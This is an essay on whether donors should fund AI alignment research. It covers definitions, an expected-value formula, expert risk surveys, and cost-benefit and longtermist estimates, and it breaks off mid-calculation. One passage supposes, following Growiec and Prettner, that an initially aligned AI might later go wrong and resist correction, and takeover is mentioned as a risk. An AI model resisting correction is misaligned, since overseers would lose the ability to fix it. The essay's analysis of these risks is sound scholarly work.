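# Is AI alignment research worth philanthropic money? The argument, the objections and the research results up to 2023

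## What the question asks, and the argument it turns on

AI alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups do this work, and since the mid-2010s philanthropic donors have paid for part of it. Holden Karnofsky gave an early version of the donors' case in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he led Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He argued that the cause was extremely important, highly neglected, and tractable enough for money to make some difference.

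Critics answer that the research has little value, but for very different reasons. Some think the danger is small. Others think the danger is real but that research cannot reduce it, or that companies would do the same work without donors' help. Still others think alignment research makes AI more powerful and so adds to the danger it is supposed to remove.

### What counts as alignment research

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that no definition of alignment is universally accepted. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a narrow one in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which says that a system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motives but not ability. An assistant who buys apples because they believe their employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Knowing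 the employer's tastes better would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. The definition also excludes methods that only confine a system, such as running it on a sealed-off computer. Christiano calls it "extremely imprecise" because it is unclear how words like "motive" apply to a machine learning system.

A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe has reason to use a broader definition, because a system with good goals that makes a ruinous mistake does as much damage as one with hostile goals. Under that definition, alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment research is technical work on methods for achieving this or checking that it has been achieved. Open Philanthropy's *Key writings on AI development from Open Philanthropy staff* (2024) describes the problem in nearly the same terms.

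Even complete success at this would remove at most part of the total risk from AI. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), points out that people's intentions may be faulty even when they express them clearly. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra writes in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"* (2023) that perfect alignment only means that a system will not deliberately disregard its designers' intent, and that the designers may intend something terrible.

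Three neighbouring kinds of work compete for the same money or the same name:

- **AI policy** covers law, regulation and international agreements. Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report on advanced AI listed research in law, ethics, economics and policy separately from technical research on the "goal-alignment" of AI systems, and a donor can fund either without the other.
- **Work on present-day harms** deals with things like biased decisions and misinformation. Some of its methods are the same as those of alignment research, but its aim is different. Christiano, in *AI alignment topics*, a call for proposals, restricted his funding to risks of irreversible effects on society's course and excluded short-term problems.
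- **Capability research** makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

Alignment research is hardest to separate from capability research. Christiano asked for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. He thereby conceded that most projects do some of both. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared chat models on benchmarks (standard tests) of alignment with human preferences and of general ability, and found that the two sets of scores rise together. A higher alignment score may therefore reflect only a bigger model. This correlation makes progress on alignment hard to measure separately, but it does not prove that any particular alignment method makes models more capable.

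Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals that researchers call alignment: carrying out tasks reliably, avoiding social harm, and preventing AI systems from taking over. These goals can conflict. For example, stopping a language model from making up facts improves reliability and may reduce misinformation, but researchers who worry about a takeover may object because it makes the system more competent. A donor who gives "to alignment" without asking which goal a project serves could end up paying for something they oppose.

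### Language models of GPT-3's generation

Most of the practical results from alignment research by the end of 2023 concern language models. A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Picking a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the computation produces sentences and eventually whole articles.

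Developers train such a model in two stages. In *pre-training*, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction developers change its parameters (the adjustable numbers in the computation) slightly to make the actual next word more probable. *Fine-tuning* is a second, much smaller round of training on selected material, such as answers that people have written or ranked.

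OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 1.5 billion parameters and 40 gigabytes for its predecessor, GPT-2 (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. They placed worked examples, typically 10 to 100, before a new problem and let the model continue the text.

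With this help GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. Memorization explains little of this, since the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training text. On word analogies from the American college entrance test, the model scored 65%, while applicants averaged 57%. About 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from human ones and were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But the model could not spell words backwards, had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. In longer passages it sometimes became incoherent or contradicted itself.

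These scores are out of date. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy staff were describing language models with human-level results on various benchmarks, and the leading models of 2026 have no difficulty with three-digit sums or questions about refrigerated cheese. A *GPT-3-class model* is a large language model about as capable as GPT-3, from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

GPT-3 also failed in a way that had little to do with ability. Fortune (2022) reported that a user who asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back a list of similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. This is a reasonable prediction, because a document that contains one such request may well contain more, but it is of no use to the person who asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concluded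 more generally that making a language model bigger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

To fix this, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and rankings. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon question with a short account of people going there and taking pictures. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training, and suggests thinking of it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This is alignment research by the definition above, but a paying customer would have noticed mainly that the product had become more useful, which is why people worry that such research speeds up AI.

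### Expected value and two ways to state a fall in risk

Nobody can promise a donor that a research grant will prevent a catastrophe. The case for such grants therefore rests on *expected value*, the average of a gamble's possible results, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose a town has a 5% chance, over the next decade, of a flood that would do $500 million of damage. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $500 million = $25 million, although it will lose either the whole sum or nothing. If flood works costing $2 million would lower the chance from 5% to 4%, their expected benefit is 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million, or $2.50 for each dollar spent.

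The risk drops by one *percentage point*, from 5% to 4%, which is a fifth, or 20%, as a *share* of the original risk. A reader who takes the 20% for percentage points will value the works at $100 million instead of $5 million. This mistake is easy to make in arguments about AI risk, because advocates and critics often give only one of the two figures.

Most research projects, unlike most flood works, achieve little. EA Funds, which distributes donors' money, acknowledges in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that most of its grants will bring modest returns or none, and that an occasional "home run" has to make up for the rest. On this view, a string of failed projects doesn't prove that the fund chose badly, and a donor may also wait many years to learn whether the portfolio was any good.

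### The argument in five premises

The case for funding alignment research needs all of the following:

1. An AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills most people or permanently ends human control of the future, is possible and would be very costly.
2. Alignment research lowers the probability of such a catastrophe.
3. The grant adds research that would not otherwise happen.
4. The research does not raise the risk by as much as it lowers it.
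5. The result beats the best other use of the money.

A short formula combines the first four:

**value per dollar = a × (p × f − h) × L / G**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | probability of an AI catastrophe without the extra research |
| f | share of that probability which the funded research removes |
| h | probability of catastrophe which the research adds, in percentage points |
| a | additional share: the part of the funded research that would not have happened without the grant |
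| L | loss if the catastrophe happens, in dollars or in lives |
| G | size of the grant |

Multiplying p by f turns a share of the risk into percentage points, so that one can subtract h. Multiplying the result by L gives the expected benefit of the funded research, multiplying by a keeps only the part that the grant brought about, and dividing by G gives the benefit per dollar. The additional share, a, applies to the harm as well as the benefit, because research that would have happened without the grant would also have had the same side effects. The fifth premise compares the benefit per dollar with the same figure for another use of the money.

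The flood works illustrate every term. They remove one fifth of a 5% risk, which is one percentage point. Suppose they also weaken an old embankment, which adds back 0.2 points. The net reduction is 0.8 points, worth $4 million. If the county would have paid for half of the works without the town, the town's $2 million produces only $2 million of benefit, and the return falls from $2.50 to $1 per dollar. If the town council has a better project available, it should fund that instead.

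Most of the factors scale the result, so halving a or L halves the value. But the research does net good only if p × f exceeds the added risk h. If h is larger, the value is negative, and a larger L makes the grant worse. Advocates therefore can't answer someone who believes that the research adds to the danger by pointing to the size of the stakes, as they often do.

Karnofsky's three criteria correspond only loosely to the formula, and none of them covers h. Importance is roughly p and L, and tractability is f for a given grant. Neglectedness relates to a, and also to f because the first projects in a field may achieve more than later ones.

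### Where the objections enter

*List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, collects over a dozen objections. Most of them amount to a claim about one factor.

| Objection | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| AI at or above human level is impossible, or will arrive slowly enough for people to correct its faults | p is small |
| AI will be safe by default, as bridges are, because engineers have every reason to make it so | p is small |
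| Even a hostile AI would not kill everyone, or the long-term future should not count for much | L is smaller |
| The problem is hopeless, or research is unproductive until more advanced systems exist to test it on | f is close to zero |
| Enough people already work on it, or companies would do it anyway | a is close to zero |
| The research, or the publicity around it, speeds up AI or feeds a race | h is large |
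| Another problem, or the same problem at a later date, is a better use of money | the alternative has the higher value per dollar |

Companies can affect p and a separately. A company might make its systems safe by its own methods, which lowers p, but never carry out the project a donor has in mind, which leaves a unchanged. Other donors also affect a. Coefficient Giving writes in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. If so, good projects can have several willing funders even in a neglected cause, and one donor's grant may partly replace another's.

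The *List of arguments against working on AI safety* records a view that combines "safe by default" and "hopeless". On this view, either AI will be safe whatever anyone does, or disaster is certain whatever anyone does. Someone who thinks the two equally likely puts the risk at 50% but expects nothing from research, because it changes the outcome in neither case. A high probability of disaster is therefore weak support for a grant by itself. The donor also needs to think there is some chance that the danger is real and that research can avert it.

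One objection is to multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous payoff. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value, however little you believe the promise. Critics suspect that the case for alignment grants relies on the same faulty reasoning. The comparison applies only if a grant changes the probability of catastrophe by a minute amount. For a single grant, the change may be that small even if the risk of catastrophe is not.

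The wiki calls all of these arguments weak except opportunity cost, the claim that some other cause deserves the money more. This is the only objection open to someone who accepts the first four premises. The wiki considers it plausible that a better cause exists but has no particular one to propose, and a donor needs a particular alternative to compare a grant with.

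## What preventing an AI catastrophe would be worth

Advocates of alignment research usually begin with two factors in the formula, the probability of a catastrophe (p) and the loss if it happens (L). If both are large, research that removes even a small share of the risk (f) could justify a lot of spending. L depends mainly on whether one counts only people alive now or also people who would live later.

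### Estimates of the probability

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10%, which is one of the most widely used estimates. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes both extinction and permanent collapse. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show that the figure is the product of two judgments, a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. They also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who in 2021 put the risk before 2070 above 10%.

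Surveys cover many more people, though in less depth. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The median rose much more than the mean, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

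In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can't defer to the experts here, because they have no common view.

Critics object that these numbers are guesses and depend on how the question is worded, and the surveys contain good evidence for this. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than the outcome in the general question. Yet the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the general question. In the 2024 survey, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect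 all occupations to be automatable until 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction at all, because it says the question promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat.

The estimates also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 researchers for the latest survey and heard from about a tenth of them, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. People who seek out the subject give much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at a public event at Harvard averaged 50.5% on a version of the general question. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the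 chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Irving was interviewed for a series whose makers found participants through their own contacts and don't claim that they are representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

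Expertise in machine learning may not help much either. Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. They may underrate the risk as a result, or it may be that people who study AI safety tend to be those who were already alarmed.

Some estimates that look comparable describe different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. "Catastrophic" outcomes included any that killed over a million people or caused financial losses above $100 billion. Such an event could be terrible and still fall far short of an AI catastrophe in the sense of the five premises.

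A forecast broken into steps still relies on guesswork. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned from the start, and that it goes wrong later and resists correction. Someone who knows nothing about any of these and assigns each a 50% chance gets a 19% chance of doom. This is close to the 20% they list for Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Their list runs from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

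Better surveys won't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is, because there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to compute a frequency. Shulman and Thornley reply that a precise estimate is often unnecessary, because it may be enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. Whether that is enough depends on what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth and what it costs.

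### The value of a statistical life

Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to pay for a crash barrier. They know it will make everyone on the road slightly safer, but not whose life it will save. So they look at what people pay for slightly more safety. Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average this would prevent one death among them. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million.

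Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra wages that dangerous jobs command. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley, and the economist Charles Jones, apply such figures to AI. This is a large extrapolation, because the figures come from risks of around one in 10,000 that strike people separately, while an AI catastrophe might kill everyone at once, and people may care about this difference. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should fear a shared risk more than an equal risk to each person separately. If they do, the standard figures are too low for this purpose.

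The method is attractive to a sceptical reader because it gives no weight to people not yet born. An American who accepts the reasoning behind seat-belt rules already accepts most of the method's assumptions.

### How much of its income a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be reasonable.

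His model has one person who stands for everybody. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, which have a discounted value V. The person therefore chooses x to make

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × V

as large as possible, where u(c) is the well-being from consumption and c + x = y. At the best choice, a dollar moved from consumption to safety costs as much well-being as it gains:

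u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the well-being from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety, multiplied by what survival is worth. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing the risk δ(x) once above and once below the line gives

x / c = [−δ′(x) × x / δ(x)] × δ(x) × [V / (u′(c) × c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then x / c equals s / (1 − s), and the condition reads

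**s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would take a risk of 1% down to 0.9999%. He uses 1% for the risk itself, over the next two decades. The value of life is in years of consumption: $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's annual consumption, is about 180. So

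0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and the best share of income to spend is slightly under 1.8%. In dollars, a person would pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to be rid of the risk altogether. Since spending is this ineffective, the best amount is only a hundredth of that, $1,000.

Jones then replaces the rough numbers with a fuller model. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half. The effectiveness term in the baseline is 0.275, over 27 times the value in the rough calculation, which is the main reason the best share is so much higher than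 1.8%.

The best amount to spend can also be zero, which happens when the first dollar spent on safety does less good than the last dollar of consumption. The model gives this result if the total risk is 0.1%, or if either the share of the risk that spending can remove or the effectiveness of spending is cut to a fifth of its baseline value. Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn parameters, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in 33.1% of the runs.

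These percentages seem too high for the risks he assumes. In the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their income in each of ten years, which is more than a year and a half of income, or about $88,000 at Jones's consumption figure. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million, so they would refuse the deal. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of sacrifice as one. If we count all ten years, the risk must be ten times as high to justify the same spending. The best share of GDP to spend is then 15.8% at a 10% risk, 8.3% at a 5% risk, and zero at the 1% baseline.

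The rough calculation needs the same correction. $1,000 per person is 1.8% of one year's consumption, but only 0.18% a year if people spread it over a decade. For the United States, that would still be about $33 billion a year, far more than anyone spends on alignment research.

After this correction, Jones's framework still supports heavy spending for someone who accepts the surveys' risk estimates of 5% or 10%, provided those estimates refer to the next decade (the survey question gave no date). It doesn't support his claim that a 1% risk would be enough under the baseline assumptions. We can infer little from the zero about the first billion dollars of research, because Jones set the effectiveness of spending by asking what an entire year's GDP would achieve. The first projects in a small field could easily achieve more per dollar than spending on that scale.

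### A package of measures and its return

Shulman and Thornley list things that the US government could do over a decade and check whether the benefits exceed the costs. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), they get a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. With a world population below 9 billion, the average American's chance of dying in such an event within ten years is around 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

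The measures on their list would, they claim, lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of it. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 in 9 people, so a 0.1-point cut in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Multiplied by 330 million Americans, this is 181,500 lives.
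3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives only at the end of the decade, and at a discount rate of 7% a year this leaves $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The package costs less than $400 billion, so it passes the cost-benefit test. Most of the assumptions in this calculation are cautious. It ignores the lives of foreigners, and it uses the lowest value of life and the highest discount rate that American agencies apply. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a discount rate of 3%, and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

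The cut in risk, however, is an assertion. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to picture an enormous set of worlds that match ours on the available evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but they offer no study of any measure's effect on the total risk. The package breaks even at a cut of 0.062 percentage points, so the cautious version would fail if the true cut were half what they claim.

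AI is also a small part of the package. Most of the money goes to vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. A footnote allows up to $10 billion of the $400 billion, or 2.5%, for AI safety and governance together. A donor therefore can't apply the whole package's favourable ratio to alignment research, because spending on pandemics might account for nearly all of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley argue that the measures against pandemics would pay for themselves just by making events like Covid-19 less frequent.

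Their numbers still give a break-even point for the AI part. At $646 billion for 0.1 points, $10 billion corresponds to about 0.0015 points. Ord's 10% per century is close to 1% per decade, so the AI money would pay for itself by removing about one seven-hundredth of the decade's risk from AI. Many people would find that easy to believe. But neither this calculation nor Jones's measures how alignment research affects the risk, so both show only how effective the research has to be to be worth the money.

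Growiec and Prettner leave out effectiveness. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and ask how large a risk of immediate extinction this planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and the planner accepts a 0.28% risk. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table behind it has 0.0028 as a fraction.) The result depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value, a parameter they set to 1.5 in the main case. At 2, the planner accepts a risk of only about 0.001%, and at 1, a risk of 45%.

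Even with a parameter of 1, which makes the planner more willing to take risks, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would still give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety and alignment research. But their figures assume that the spending is certain to remove the risk, so they are an upper limit, and a research programme that might fail is worth less.

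### Adding people who do not yet exist

So far L has covered only people alive today or, in Shulman and Thornley's case, mostly such people. Human extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who would have been born later. When Jones adds only one future generation, the same size as the present one, to his baseline, optimal spending nearly doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now, include far more future people.

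Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives if it stays habitable for a billion years. On that figure, cutting extinction risk by one millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. In *The Precipice*, Ord also treats the loss of this future as a central reason to care about existential risk.

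Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill applied the idea to AI in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They assume that the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe in the next century (p) is at least 0.1%, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen (f). Multiplying p by f gives 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. They then multiply this by the expected number of future people, for which their main estimate is 10²⁴. On these figures, every $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives. With their lower estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ people, the equivalent is a million lives and 100 lives respectively.

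With numbers like these, neither p nor the exact population matters much. Greaves and MacAskill regard their assumptions about risk as conservative, but their claim about what $1 billion achieves is again a judgment. Shulman and Thornley's package works out at about one chance in 400,000 of preventing a catastrophe per billion dollars, and Jones's baseline at about one in 8 million for the first billion. None of the three papers measures this chance, and their estimates differ by a factor of around 80.

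Shulman and Thornley, who are sympathetic to longtermism, think governments can't use this argument because it would justify too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a tiny fall in the risk justifies almost any sacrifice today. A government could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization, or paying scientists large salaries not to work on anything slightly dangerous. Voters would throw out a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and they expect this to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy based on the longtermist argument would. The political objection doesn't apply to private donors, who have no voters to face. But a donor who fully accepts the argument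 still has reason to give up nearly everything for a very small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection to the large numbers. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he grants that the risk is high and that future people count as much as present ones, but questions how long the future will be. Preventing a catastrophe this century doesn't prevent one in the next. If every century is as dangerous as this one, humanity is unlikely to survive long enough for 10²⁴ people to live.

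Suppose that each century carries the same risk r of extinction, and that each century which people survive is worth v. If they get through the present one, they have v for certain. They have a 1 − r chance of surviving the next as well, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the one after, and so on. The expected value of surviving this century is therefore

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v / r

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected value of humanity's future is only five centuries' worth. Growiec and Prettner use the same relation in continuous time, where a constant hazard rate m gives humanity an expected lifespan of 1/m.

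Now suppose that someone removes a share f of this century's risk. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of survival rises by f × r. The gain is

f × r × v / r = **f × v**

and r has dropped out. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. A higher risk means that there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future that one is trying to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Advocates who stress how dangerous the world is therefore don't strengthen the case for the far future unless they also explain why the danger will end.

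Even one century of human life is worth a great deal. The table applies Greaves and MacAskill's figure, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe for $1 billion, to different views of whose lives are at stake. It uses a present population of 8 billion and an assumed 10 billion lives in each future century.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Lives saved per $1 billion | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
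| People alive now | 8 billion | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| Everyone, with a constant 20% risk per century | 50 billion | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| Everyone, Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate | 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | $1 |
| Everyone, their main estimate | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁹ | a ten-billionth of a dollar |

If Thorstad's assumption of constant risk is right, counting future people as well as those alive now cuts the cost of saving a life about sixfold, from $12,500 to $2,000. This could matter a lot to a donor comparing causes, because the best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, which falls between the two figures. But the expected number of future lives is then no longer in the trillions, so it can't make up for an error in f. If $1 billion reduces the risk by only a tenth as much as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, the cost rises to $20,000 per life, and alignment research saves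 fewer lives per dollar than those charities.

Thorstad also considers the longtermist reply that later centuries will be better or more populous than this one. If the value of each century grows linearly (v, 2v, 3v and so on), the gain becomes f × v / r, which at a 20% risk is five times the gain without growth. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 45 times as large. Both increases are large, but far smaller than the increase from 50 billion lives to 10²⁴.

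To get the huge values back, one has to assume that the risk will fall steeply and stay low. Longtermists call this assumption the time of perils. On this view, people now have the power to destroy themselves and have not yet learned to control it, but if they survive this stage they will be safe for a very long time. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries instead of five, and the gain is 2,000 × f × v. The gain depends heavily on how soon the danger ends. If ten more centuries at 20% come first, the multiplier falls from 2,000 to about 216. If fifty come first, it falls to 1.03, almost the same as if the risk stayed at 20% forever.

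Economists have proposed a reason to expect such a fall. Jones describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which people are advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on safety. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend a rising share of their income on staying alive. Growiec and Prettner discuss a version in which this spending eventually lowers the hazard, but they add that a lack of coordination could prevent this decline. A race between companies or countries is such a case, because each bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit.

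AI may itself end the dangerous period. An aligned system far more capable than people could design vaccines, enforce nuclear disarmament or help humanity settle other planets. But it could also design pathogens, and Growiec and Prettner find it unclear in advance which effect would be larger. They also think a system that starts out aligned might go wrong later, when its goals no longer fit a changed world and it resists correction. In that case, solving alignment once wouldn't end the danger from AI.

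Even a permanent solution to alignment would not justify figures like a trillion lives per $100 if it removed only the risk from AI. Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at about one in six, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. If those 10 points disappeared permanently and nothing else changed, each later century would still carry a risk of nearly 7%. The gain would be about 2.5 × f × v, where f is the share of this century's total risk that is removed. To justify the larger figures, a longtermist has to believe that surviving the arrival of AI will also make people safe from pandemics, war and future inventions for a million years or more. Someone might believe this because they expect an aligned AI to run the world's defences. That prediction is much more specific than "AI might kill everyone", and the surveys of AI researchers provide no evidence for it.

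### Tiny chances of vast gains

Even if the time of perils is real and the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, some people refuse to let that decide what they do with their money, because the chance of making any difference is so small. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a $100,000 grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Anyone who will act on such odds whenever the possible benefit is large enough seems to have no grounds for refusing the stranger in Pascal's mugging.

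Ignoring chances below some threshold is the obvious solution, but it has awkward results, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. If you could save a million people for certain, you would probably give that up for a 99.9% chance of saving a billion. You would then accept a slightly lower chance of saving a thousand times as many, and so on. Each trade looks sensible, but after 20,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about two in a billion. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, which means turning down a vastly greater good because it is very slightly less likely.

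Another way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that value grows without limit. If each additional life matters less than the last, so that even infinitely many have finite value, then some probabilities are too small for any prize to make up for them. Growiec and Prettner's planner values consumption this way in the main case, so the planner won't accept more than a small risk of extinction for any amount of growth. The idea is harder to accept for lives, because it means that saving a person is worth less when many other people exist.

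Neither problem affects the argument from people alive now. At most 8 billion lives are at stake, and a donor who accepts the argument is like a government paying for a crash barrier that will probably never save any particular driver. A single grant still has only a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, but the chances from many grants add up. This is a problem for threshold rules. A donor who ignores all probabilities below one in a million would fund a $1 billion research programme with a one in 100,000 chance of success, but would reject each of the 10,000 grants of $100,000 that make it up.

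## How much risk a dollar of research removes

Nobody has measured f, the share of the risk of an AI catastrophe that a given amount of research removes. Measuring it would require counting the catastrophes in many worlds that did the research and many that didn't. A donor can't learn the answer afterwards either, because a world that survives may have been safe anyway. Jones had to choose a value for the effectiveness term in his model for the same reason. Donors have to choose among several assumptions about how research and risk are related, and the estimated value of a grant depends heavily on which one they accept.

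### Doublings and thresholds

One simple assumption is that each doubling of total effort removes the same share of the remaining risk, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. This is plausible if researchers take up the easiest useful projects first. Someone in an online discussion of alignment careers suggested 5–10% of the risk per doubling, which is also a guess.

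Suppose the world will spend $1 billion on alignment research anyway, each doubling removes 7% of the risk, and a donor adds $10 million. Adding 1% to the total is only 0.0144 of a doubling, so

f = 1 − 0.93^0.0144 = 0.10%

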